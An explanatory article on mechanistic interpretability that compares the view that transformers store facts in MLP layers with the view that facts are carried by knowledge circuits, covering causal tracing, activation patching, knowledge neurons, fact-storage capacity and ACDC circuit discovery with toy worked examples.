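# Knowledge circuits in pre-trained language models and how they differ from facts localized in MLP layers

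## How a transformer completes a factual sentence

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Most current language models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. They learn many facts during pre-training, when they are trained to predict the next word in a huge body of text. Given "The official language of France is", a pre-trained model usually gives "French" the highest probability. The prompt does not contain that answer, so it has to come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted.

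Researchers disagree about how a transformer's weights store a fact. One account places each fact in particular multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, the blocks that process each word position separately. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* that a fact instead depends on a knowledge circuit, a set of cooperating components and connections that the model needs to produce the answer.

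Both camps write a fact as a knowledge triple (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. Here the triple is (France, official language, French). The prompt supplies the subject and the relation and stops before the object. One triple can have many prompts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) treats "Paris is located in" and "Paris is situated in" as two wordings of the same fact. Plenty of real knowledge fits the format badly, since an encyclopedia sentence may link its subject to its object through several relations at once. Experimenters mostly use triples anyway, because a short prompt with a one-word answer is easy to score.

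### From tokens to a probability

These models are decoder-only transformers, the GPT type, and they first split the text into tokens, which may be whole words or fragments. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside such models, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. If we assume for simplicity that every word of the prompt about France is one token, the prompt has six positions, with "France" at the fifth and "is" at the sixth.

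The model looks up a vector for each token, and this vector starts the residual stream at that position, a running total to which every later component adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. What one layer adds stays in the stream for later layers to use unless some component cancels it. The vector has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

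Each layer makes two kinds of addition. Attention heads come first, and they move information between positions. At position i, a head computes

head output = Σ_(j≤i) a_(i,j) · x_j · W_OV

where x_j is the stream vector at position j, the weights a_(i,j) are positive and sum to one, and W_OV is a fixed matrix that transforms whatever the head copies. One part of the head's weights determines which positions it draws on and another part determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are separable.

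The sum runs only over positions up to i, so a head never draws on later words. In the French prompt, the relation comes before the subject, so the heads at "France" can already bring in "official language". In "The Colosseum is in the city of", the subject comes first, so the vectors at "Colosseum" cannot depend on the relation, which can enter only at later positions.

The MLP layer comes next and works on each position separately. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write its output as a sum over neurons:

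MLP output = Σ_u n_u · w_out,u

Each neuron u has an input weight vector and an output weight vector. The model takes the dot product of the stream and the input vector, then applies a nonlinear function to get the activation n_u. It scales the output vector by n_u and adds the result to the stream. This structure resembles a key-value memory, and the argument that MLP layers store facts is based on that resemblance.

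After the last layer, the unembedding matrix, W_U, converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. Only the scores at the final position are used to predict the next word, so information about France must move from the fifth position to the sixth. Only attention heads move information between positions, so any account of factual recall must give them some role in this prompt. Views differ on whether the heads only move the answer or also help produce it.

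### The model as a graph

Yao and colleagues write the change that one layer makes as

R_l = R_(l−1) + Σ_j A_(l,j) + M_l, with R_0 = I

Here R_l is the residual stream after layer l, A_(l,j) is the output of head j in that layer, M_l is the output of its MLP, and I is the input embedding. Substituting the equation into itself, layer by layer, leaves a plain sum:

R_L = I + Σ_l (Σ_j A_(l,j) + M_l)

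The final state is the embedding plus everything that any head or MLP has added. Because W_U is a linear map, the score for "French" splits the same way, into one contribution per component. (Transformers also rescale the stream before each block, so the split is exact only if one holds the scaling factor fixed.)

The same substitution works for the input of any component in the middle of the model. A head in layer 10 receives the embedding plus the outputs of all heads and MLPs in layers 1 to 9. The MLP in layer 10 also receives the outputs of the heads in its own layer. If we treat each term in such a sum as an edge from one component to another, we get the computational graph, whose nodes are the input, the heads, the MLPs and the output. A toy model with two layers, each with two heads and an MLP, has 8 nodes and 26 edges, because every pair of nodes has an edge except the two heads within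 a layer, which run in parallel.

An experimenter can cut a single edge, such as the one from head A to MLP B, by removing A's term from B's input while every other component still receives A's output. A circuit is what remains after the experimenter cuts the edges that make little difference to some behaviour.

Researchers can also trace whole routes from input to output. In a simplified two-layer model with one head per layer and no MLPs, four routes lead to the logits: directly from the input, through the first head, through the second head, and through both in turn. If each head's attention pattern is held fixed, the logits are exactly the sum of four terms, one per route. Elhage and colleagues worked out this expansion for attention-only models of at most two layers, and reported much less success in understanding MLP layers. When a model includes MLPs, the edges are still well defined,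 but the output no longer splits into one term per route, because an MLP's response to two inputs together can differ from the sum of its responses to each alone. The exact expansion therefore excludes the MLP layers, where one side of the dispute locates facts.

### Ablation and patching

To learn what a component does, researchers remove its contribution and see what happens to the answer. This is ablation, and the methods differ in what they put in the gap:

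- Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros.
- Mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over some set of prompts.
- Resample ablation replaces it with the output that the same component gives on one different prompt.

Yao and colleagues used zero as the replacement value when finding their circuits, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is not necessarily neutral for a model. If a head always adds roughly the same large vector, later layers will have adapted to it in training, so removing it can do damage unrelated to France. Averages and resampled values keep the model's activations closer to their usual range.

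The choice of ablation method can change a circuit's faithfulness score, which measures how closely the circuit reproduces the full model when everything outside it is ablated. A score therefore means little unless the method is reported with it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) re-examines a well-known circuit in the small model GPT-2. The circuit handles prompts in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". Resample ablation gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was statistically significant only when the experimenters ablated whole nodes rather than edges. The score also changed with the number of prompts averaged.

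Resample ablation belongs to a broader technique, activation patching, in which one copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the procedure. Adapted to the French example, it runs as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The official language of France is" and "The official language of Spain is".
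2. Run the model on the Spain prompt and save its internal values.
3. Run it on the France prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved value.
4. Compare the logits of "French" and "Spanish" with those of an undisturbed run.
5. Repeat for every component of interest.

Unlike plain ablation, patching controls for what the two prompts have in common. Both are in English and ask for a country's language, so a component that handles only those features gives much the same output in both runs, and patching it changes little. Larger effects come from patching components that distinguish France from Spain.

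Here is an invented example with two components, an MLP at the country's position and a head at the last position.

| Run | Logit of "French" | Logit of "Spanish" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| France prompt, undisturbed | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| Spain prompt, undisturbed | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| France prompt with the MLP's output from the Spain run | 4.5 | 3.5 | +1 |
| France prompt with the head's output from the Spain run | 5.5 | 2.5 | +3 |
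| France prompt with both outputs from the Spain run | 2.5 | 5.5 | −3 |

The two unpatched runs differ by 8. Patching only the MLP closes 3 of that gap and patching only the head closes 1, so the MLP looks fairly important and the head looks minor. If the effects added up, patching both would close 4 and leave the two answers tied. Instead, it closes 7, and the answer flips to "Spanish". Each component partly compensated for the loss of the other, so patching them one at a time understated the importance of both.

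The direction of a patch also affects what it tests. The patches in the table copy values from the Spain run into the France run, which tests whether a component is necessary for the answer. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising. Denoising copies values from the France run into the Spain run and tests whether the component is sufficient to bring "French" back. Neither result implies the other. If the answer needs two components together, denoising them one at a time will miss both, because restoring only one doesn't bring the answer back. Noising will miss both when either is enough alone, since the model can still produce the answer with one broken. Causal tracing, the main source of evidence for facts in mid-layer MLPs, is a variant of denoising that adds random noise to the subject's embedding and then restores single states from the clean run.

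Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one component at a time to assemble a circuit generally cannot reveal whether that component's effect would survive a change in another. They modelled the ways in which components might combine as polynomials of degree three or less. When the components feed one another linearly, single patches leave 30% of the dimensions of that space untested with two components and 71.4% with five. They also tested two connected heads in the John-and-Mary circuit jointly, and in the median run changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size. Single patches therefore missed almost nothing for that pair, but one pair on a copying task is weak evidence about factual recall, which also involves MLPs.

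### Reading a state through the vocabulary

Patching shows that a state matters, but not what it contains. To find that out, researchers usually start with the logit lens. The model normally applies the unembedding only after its last layer. The logit lens applies it to the residual stream at an earlier layer and lists the tokens that would score highest if the model stopped there. Early layers often give odd or superficial continuations, and later ones settle on the final answer. Yao and colleagues do the same with the output of a single head or MLP to see which tokens that component promotes.

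The logit lens assumes that intermediate states already have roughly the same format as the final one, which is not always true. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) gives an example in which the logit lens produces nothing interpretable from GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, while a version with a trained correction for each layer gives interpretable output in those earlier layers. Uninterpretable output from the logit lens is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing.

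Even a clear reading needs careful interpretation. Lincroft and colleagues applied the lens at layer 20 to the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, and it ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third. When they patched that state into "The Colosseum is in the city of", the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris", so the state held what the model needed to name the city. The lens gives a partial view of a state's contents, and only an intervention can show whether later components use them. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) likewise urge caution about what one may conclude from the mere presence of information in a network.

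### Storing, retrieving and editing

Researchers in this area often conflate three questions: which weights store a fact, which computation retrieves it for a given prompt, and which weights someone could edit to change the model's answer.

Ablation and patching provide direct evidence about retrieval, since they alter a single run and leave the weights unchanged. Showing where a fact is stored takes a further argument. For example, zeroing one head could destroy the answer "French" either because the head's weights contain the link between France and French, or because the head copies whatever the "France" position holds, as it would for any other country, and contains nothing about France itself.

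Behavioural tests also show that a model can store a fact and still fail to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when prompted with the preceding text of the article. They counted it as known only if the model could answer four questions about it, in two phrasings and in both directions. A model may be able to say where Oasis played their first gig and still fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without intermediate reasoning. A wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that a model has not stored the fact, although the strict standard for knowing accounts for some of the gap and the test does not identify which weights are involved.

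Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing finds where a model carries information about a fact during a run, but does not show where best to edit the weights. They suggest that a change in one layer may override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit at a layer would not show that the original fact was stored there.

With these questions apart, the three main views of where a fact such as (France, official language, French) resides are easier to state:

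- On the localized-memory view, identifiable MLP layers or neurons store the fact. Attention heads mainly carry what those MLPs produce to the position where the model needs it.
- On the circuit view, a particular subgraph of attention heads and MLPs carries the fact through their cooperation. The heads contribute to the knowledge as well as transporting it, so an account of the MLPs alone leaves part of the fact out.
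- On the third view, which Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, defend, the model has several interchangeable paths to the same fact, each a different set of layers that is enough to produce the answer. The fact is then distributed across many layers, and no single path is its location.

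## The case that facts are stored in MLP layers

MLP layers hold about two thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, but early research on how transformers work concentrated on attention. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* that MLP layers act as memories, which match patterns in the text and add predictions about what comes next. The localized-memory view grew out of that proposal. Its supporters later linked particular neurons and layers to facts and worked out how many facts an MLP can hold.

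### Keys and values

Leaving out bias terms, Geva and colleagues write an MLP layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the vector at one position and f is a nonlinear function. In their model f is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. This is the same sum over neurons as before, but a neuron's input weight vector (a row of K) is now called its key, its output weight vector (a row of V) is called its value, and its activation is called its coefficient.

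On this reading, a key detects a pattern in the text so far, and its value pushes the prediction towards certain tokens. In the French example, a hypothetical neuron would have a key that matches hidden states about France and a value that raises the logit of "French".

To see what real keys match, Geva and colleagues sampled ten keys from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons per layer. For each of the 160 keys, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings from the training data that produced the highest coefficients. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65–80% of the retrieved texts.

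Keys in layers 1 to 9 mostly matched surface features. One key in the first layer matched texts that ended in "substitutes". From layer 10 upwards, the patterns had more to do with meaning. One key in layer 16 matched passages about television shows, and one in layer 10 matched statements that something is part of a group. In a second test, deleting the last word of a text changed the coefficients less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with upper keys depending less on exact wording. However, only one annotator judged each key, and the 25 strongest matches show little about how a neuron behaves when it is moderately active.

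The values were harder to interpret than the keys. Geva and colleagues converted each value into a probability distribution over the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does with a state, and checked whether its top token was the word that followed the key's strongest training example. Agreement was close to zero in layers 1 to 10 and rose to 3.5% in the upper layers. Although this is low, a random guess would agree only 0.0004% of the time, so keys and values are clearly related.

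Single neurons rarely determined a prediction. A typical text activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68% of cases, the top token of the layer's combined output was not the top token of any single neuron's value. When the layer's top token did match a neuron's, it was often a very common word such as "the". So even in the founding study, an MLP layer did not hold one separate fact in each neuron. The study also examined ordinary text prediction, and the patterns it found were word endings, topics and time ranges, not facts about named entities.

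The key-value reading has lasted. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returned to it and reached the conclusion in its title. (Sparse autoencoders are networks that researchers train separately to break a model's activations into understandable parts.)

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) looked for neurons associated with particular facts. They studied BERT, a model that fills in a blank using the text on both sides. The version they used has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all, and they examined each neuron's activation at the position of the blank. Their data covered 27,738 facts from 34 relations, with an average of between eight and nine differently worded prompts per relation.

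They scored neurons with a method called integrated gradients. Let P(w) be the probability of the correct answer when the experimenter fixes one neuron's activation at w, and let w̄ be the activation it normally has on that prompt. The score is

Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

The method raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation and adds up the changes in probability along the way. Dai and colleagues approximated this integral with 20 steps. Because only one neuron changes, the exact integral equals P(w̄) − P(0), the drop in probability from zeroing that neuron alone. If the answer "Dublin" has a probability of 0.40 normally and 0.31 without the neuron, the neuron scores 0.09.

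A neuron can score highly on a prompt because it helps with the grammar or the wording, so Dai and colleagues added a filter:

1. Take several prompts that express the same fact in different words.
2. On each prompt, keep the neurons that score more than a fifth as high as the best one.
3. Of these, keep only the neurons that pass on a large share of the prompts, starting from 70%.

This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact. Dai and colleagues adjusted the share in the last step until the average fell between two and five, so it does not measure how many neurons a fact needs. The overlaps between facts are more informative. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, compared with only 0.09 for two facts with different relations. When Dai and colleagues instead picked the most active neurons, without using gradients, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. Most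 of the knowledge neurons were in the topmost layers.

Setting a fact's knowledge neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17%. Zeroing the most active neurons instead lowered it by only 1.47%, and doubling them lowered it by 1.27%. Dai and colleagues chose knowledge neurons using a score that favors neurons whose removal lowers this probability, so part of the drop is expected. The gain from doubling is better evidence because it does not follow from the selection method in the same way. The model still kept about 71% of the original probability on average without the knowledge neurons, which makes it unlikely that they alone hold the fact.

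Dai and colleagues also collected sentences from the web to see when the neurons become active. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on sentences that contained both the subject and the object (with the object masked), 0.019 on sentences retrieved for the subject alone, and −0.018 on random text. For the fact that Dublin is the capital of Ireland, the sentences with the highest activation called Dublin the capital, while those with the lowest mentioned both places but not that relation. This suggests that the neurons' activation depends on the relation as well as on the two names.

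In a first attempt at editing, they subtracted the old object's embedding from the neurons' values and added eight times the new object's embedding. The new object became the model's top answer in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they altered random neurons. They also erased the values of 20 neurons that recurred across facts about birthplaces. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 106.6% on birthplace prompts and by 1.1% on other relations.

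Researchers have since applied the approach to models that handle images as well as text. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports neurons that influenced the target knowledge more than those found by an earlier method, but that also affected other knowledge more.

The original design limits what it can reveal about storage because Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the blank, where the model has to produce the answer. The neurons they identified were mostly near the top of the network, and by that point attention has had many layers to bring in information from the subject. A neuron there might retrieve the capital of Ireland, or it might only strengthen an answer that came from elsewhere. Distinguishing these possibilities requires tracing the fact across positions as well as layers.

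### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, did this for GPT-type models. Their method, causal tracing, compares three runs of the same prompt. With "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the answer is "Seattle", it goes as follows:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the experimenter saves every internal state.
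2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The model loses information about the subject and will probably get the answer wrong.
3. In the restored run, the experimenter corrupts the subject again but puts back the clean value of one state, at one position and layer. Everything after that point runs as usual.

Two differences summarize the result, where P is the probability of "Seattle" in each run:

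Total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

Indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

A state with a large indirect effect carries enough information about the Space Needle to restore much of the correct answer's probability, even though the subject's embeddings are still noisy.

Meng and colleagues ran this on GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, using 1,000 facts that it could complete correctly. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and about 8.5% in the corrupted run, and they give the average total effect as 18.6 percentage points. Restoring different parts of the model produced these average gains:

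| What the experimenters restored | Where | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One complete state | Last subject token, layer 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP outputs | Last subject token, around layer 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last subject token | 1.6 |
| Attention outputs | Last prompt token, around layer 32 | about 8 |

Late states at the last prompt token matter, as expected, because the model's prediction comes from there. The new finding was an early site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. For the Space Needle, a single state at "Needle" can restore much of the answer. The early site depends mainly on MLPs and the late site mainly on attention.

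The MLP and attention rows show the effect of restoring ten adjacent layers at a time. When Meng and colleagues restored the output of a single MLP or attention layer, the effect was generally negligible, and they concluded that the decisive information builds up over several layers. "Localized" here therefore means a band of about ten of the 48 layers, which is much broader than a handful of neurons.

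A clean state at the early site might still help only because it identifies the subject, while the recall happens somewhere else. To check, Meng and colleagues restored a clean state at a given layer but froze the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so the MLPs could no longer respond to the clean state.

With the MLPs severed, clean states in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. This suggests that a low-layer state identifies the Space Needle and the MLPs above it add facts about the landmark, whereas a higher-layer state already contains those facts. Severing attention instead produced no such gap between lower and higher layers. This test is stronger evidence for MLP recall than the indirect effects alone because it shows that the effect of the clean subject information depends on the middle MLPs.

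The pattern held when Meng and colleagues also corrupted the token after the subject, and when they drew the noise from other distributions. But for the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi" rather than "Electric", and for some facts no token of the subject stood out. The traces looked similar in GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion), except that attention in the first layers mattered more at the last subject token. Meng and colleagues suggest that attention weights may play a larger part in storing facts in those two models, or that the models, which have fewer layers, may have to gather the subject's name in just one or two layers.

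### What the view assigns to MLPs and to attention

Meng and colleagues hypothesize from these traces that MLPs in the middle layers take in a state that identifies a subject and output memorized properties of that subject. They propose that these outputs add up in the residual stream at the subject's last token, and that attention in higher layers then copies the sum to the last token of the prompt.

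The hypothesis specifies the type of module, range of layers and token position where a fact is stored, but it does not assign the fact to a single layer. Meng and colleagues conjecture that any of the middle MLPs could store any fact equally well. They tested this by writing new facts into a single middle MLP with their editing method, ROME.

Supporters of the view differ on how small a unit stores a fact. Dai and colleagues attribute each fact to a few "knowledge neurons". Meng and colleagues treat a layer's whole output matrix as one memory, in which the key for a fact is a pattern of activation across all the layer's neurons. Evidence against knowledge neurons therefore doesn't necessarily count against the view that MLP layers store facts.

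On this account, the model still needs attention to move information between tokens. Many names span several tokens, so heads have to move information about "Space" to the "Needle" token before an MLP can recognize the landmark. Heads also have to carry the recalled properties to the end of the prompt.

In "The Space Needle is in downtown", the state at "Needle" cannot depend on "in downtown", because attention heads never draw on later words. The MLPs at "Needle" can therefore only recall a range of properties, such as the city, the architect and the height, and something at a later position has to pick out the city. The hypothesis describes attention as copying the summed information, but does not explain this selection. The traces also do not settle whether heads add knowledge of their own, as other researchers argue they do.

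### How many facts an MLP can hold

Even if causal tracing identifies the right location, an MLP might be too small or too unreliable to store the facts that a model learns. To study this, theorists have built fact-storing MLPs by choosing the weights with a formula instead of training them.

The simplest version is a Hebbian memory, a matrix that is the sum of one term per fact:

W = Σ_i v_i k_iᵀ

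Here k_i is the key vector for fact i and v_i is its value vector. Multiplying W by a query q returns every value, weighted by how closely its key resembles the query:

W q = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q)

Suppose the layer has only two neurons, and take three facts about official languages. Each key gives the activations of the two neurons: (1, 0) for France, (0, 1) for Spain and (0.6, 0.8) for Japan. For simplicity, each value vector stands for one answer and doesn't overlap with the others, so the output consists of three separate scores.

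| Query | French | Spanish | Japanese | Margin of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Spain (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Japan (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Spain with noise (0.4, 0.9) | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.96 | −0.06 |

The memory answers all three exact queries correctly, although it has fewer neurons than facts. Each neuron takes part in more than one fact, so none represents only "French". The score of 1 for the right answer is the signal, and the other scores are cross-talk caused by overlap between the keys. In the last row, the query for Spain is slightly inexact, and the cross-talk is large enough that "Japanese" gets the highest score.

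*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) defines storage in the same terms. An MLP stores a set of facts if, for every key, its output has a larger dot product with the right value than with any other value. With K keys and V possible answers, there are V^K ways to assign answers to keys, so any model needs at least K · log₂ V bits to tell them apart. A million facts with a thousand possible answers would need about ten million bits, or five million parameters if each parameter could hold two bits.

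Storing one fact per neuron would take far more parameters than necessary. A neuron in the BERT model that Dai and colleagues studied has 768 input weights and 768 output weights, and it would use all of them to store about ten bits. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, make the general point that models with facts in individual neurons scale worse than the theoretical optimum. In experiments, the capacity of trained language models to store facts grows at the optimal rate. If MLPs hold those facts, they probably hold them as overlapping patterns, which fits Meng and colleagues' version of the view better than the idea of dedicated neurons.

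Dugan and colleagues' construction uses an encoder MLP to map each key to a compressed code and a linear decoder to expand the code into an output that selects the right answer. The construction needs 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the best earlier one, and its parameter count grows with the number of facts in the same way as it does in MLPs trained by gradient descent.

Garcia and colleagues use a different design, which behaves like a Hebbian memory with squared similarities. An overlap of 0.8 between two keys then counts as only 0.64, while a key's match with itself stays at 1. For keys and values spread evenly in all directions, they show that

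smallest margin ≥ 1 − C · √(F log F / (m d))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the width of the vectors and C a constant. To keep the margin above a fixed level, m · d has to grow about as fast as F log F. The number of parameters is proportional to m · d, so N parameters can hold on the order of N / log N facts. This matches the theoretical limit when the number of possible answers grows along with the number of facts.

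The margin matters because attention supplies the MLP's query. Garcia and colleagues trained an attention-only block to find a key among junk tokens, froze it, and inserted a fact-storing MLP. The MLP stored every fact once its smallest margin was above zero, but the combined block answered reliably only when the margin was clearly larger, because the heads passed on slightly wrong queries, as in the last row of the toy example. Dugan and colleagues also found a tradeoff between how many facts an MLP holds and how well a transformer can use it. So even a model whose MLPs hold all the facts depends on its attention heads for good queries.

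In these small models, the facts are clearly stored in the MLP. Dugan and colleagues replaced the MLP in a one-layer transformer with one that stored different facts, and the transformer gave the new answers accurately without further training. Its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%.

It is less clear what this implies about pre-trained models. Garcia and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, one can rewrite any MLP of the usual form exactly as a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs. But that holds whatever the MLP computes, including grammar or arithmetic, so it cannot be evidence that a particular MLP stores facts. The constructions remove the objection to the localized-memory view that MLPs lack the capacity to store facts, but they do not show that pre-training arrives at the same solution.

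### Tracing in diffusion and mixture-of-experts models

Most of the causal evidence came from models that predict text from left to right. The last subject token is the first position where these models have the whole name, so the early site might only reflect the order in which the models process words. Masked diffusion models offer a way to check this because they learn to fill in masked tokens anywhere in a text, and every position can draw on every other, including later ones.

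Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, compared two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, with left-to-right models of similar size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. All four had an early site at the last subject token, mainly in the MLPs of the early-to-middle layers, and a late site dominated by attention. In LLaDA and Dream, zeroing MLP outputs and scoring those outputs with gradients pointed to the same layers.

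The effect was weaker in the diffusion models. Park and Jo measured how much of the gap between the clean and corrupted runs a restoration closes. On the facts each model was most confident about, the peak at the early site was 85.9% for LLaMA-3 but 31.0% for LLaDA, and 77.0% for Qwen2.5 but 52.6% for Dream. A difference remained when they compared facts on which the paired models were equally confident. They conclude that recall is more spread out in the diffusion models.

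Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so its agreement with Qwen2.5 is not very independent. LLaDA is the better test because its developers trained it from scratch. Its results support the location that Meng and colleagues found, but it also has the weakest concentration there.

Mixture-of-experts models split each MLP layer into many smaller MLPs, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. This raises the question of whether a fact stored in a layer is stored in one expert. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, corrupted the subject as Meng and colleagues had done, but restored expert outputs at the last token of the prompt. Their results therefore concern the end of recall and do not test the early site. The researchers also state that the effects of restoring these outputs do not identify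 where a model stores knowledge.

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token to 8 of 128 experts, layer 44 of 48 had the strongest effect. One expert accounted for 51.4% of that layer's effect on average. Restoring this expert's output from the matching prompt helped, while using its output from a different fact did not, so its contribution was specific to the fact, but it never made the correct answer the model's first choice.

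Mixtral, which uses 2 of 8 experts, gave a different result. The expert that Lu and colleagues selected helped less than the other active expert. The pair restored the layer's effect, and on average did so better than other pairs. An MLP layer's effect can thus come largely from one expert in one model and from a combination of experts in another.

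## The case that facts are carried by circuits

Researchers who look for knowledge neurons or run causal traces measure how much individual parts of a model affect an answer. Yao and colleagues thought this approach missed how the parts work together. They pointed out that editing methods based on the localized-memory view often generalize poorly, have severe side effects, or leave the model unable to use the new fact. Other researchers had found that different types of knowledge are often in the same areas of a model, which suggested that the idea of knowledge neurons was too simple. In slides about their paper, Yao and colleagues also cite a finding that editing knowledge neurons is not enough to overturn a model's predictions.

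These objections count mainly against the idea that each fact has dedicated neurons, since storing facts as overlapping patterns would also put many types of fact in the same weights. An edit can also fail for reasons unrelated to where the original fact is stored. The case for circuits therefore depends mostly on whether researchers can find circuits that produce facts without the rest of the model.

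Earlier research had found circuits for several tasks, but in the best-known of these tasks, such as the John-and-Mary task, the model only has to copy the answer from the prompt. Yao and colleagues wanted to know whether circuits can also be found when the answer has to come from the model's weights.

### What counts as a knowledge circuit

For a fact k = (s, r, o), Yao and colleagues define the knowledge circuit C_k as the nodes and edges of the computational graph that are essential for predicting the object o from the subject s and the relation r. Each node represents an attention head or MLP layer at all token positions, so the circuit for the French example can include an MLP layer without showing whether that layer matters at "France" or at "is".

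They also expect the circuit to work alone. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025), which extends the idea to models that are still learning, states explicitly that a knowledge circuit should independently reproduce the full model's behaviour on the relevant task. Each edge must be necessary for that behaviour, and the edges together must be sufficient to produce it. The search for a circuit checks only necessity, so sufficiency needs a separate test.

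### Searching edge by edge

Yao and colleagues found their circuits with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed to replace a slow manual process. Researchers had been choosing a behaviour and a set of prompts, deciding how finely to divide the model, and then patching repeatedly to strip away whatever the behaviour did not need. ACDC automates the last step. As Yao and colleagues apply it to facts, it works like this:

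1. Start with the complete graph and sort its nodes from the output back to the input.
2. At each node, go through the incoming edges, starting with those from later layers.
3. Replace what one edge carries with zero and run the model on the prompts.
4. Compute the edge's score, S(e) = log p(o | graph) − log p(o | graph without e).
5. If S(e) is below a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
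6. Continue until there are no edges left to test.

Yao and colleagues define the first term of the score using the full graph. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm instead uses the graph that remains after earlier deletions, and the example below follows that version. Yao and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005. A score of 0.01 means that removing the edge lowers the probability of the right answer by about 1% of its value, for example from 0.500 to 0.495.

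Suppose a hypothetical model has one head and one MLP, with five edges if the direct edge from input to output is left out. The full model gives "French" a probability of 0.50, and the threshold is 0.02.

| Edge tested | p("French") before | p("French") without the edge | S(e) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP → output | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.92 | Keep |
| Head → output | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.01 | Delete |
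| Head → MLP | 0.495 | 0.30 | 0.50 | Keep |
| Input → MLP | 0.495 | 0.55 | −0.11 | Delete |
| Input → head | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2.40 | Keep |

The circuit is a single chain from the input through the head and the MLP to the output. It gives "French" a probability of 0.55, higher than the full model's 0.50, because it leaves out the edge from the input to the MLP (fourth row). That edge lowered the probability of the correct answer, so removing it gave a negative score, which is always below the threshold. A search with this score therefore deletes every edge that it finds is lowering that probability.

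Conmy and colleagues normally use a different metric, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the whole output distribution moves from the full model's. ACDC can then keep an edge that suppresses the right answer, because deleting it also changes the output. But ACDC still tended to miss such components, and it recovered those in the John-and-Mary circuit only at very small thresholds.

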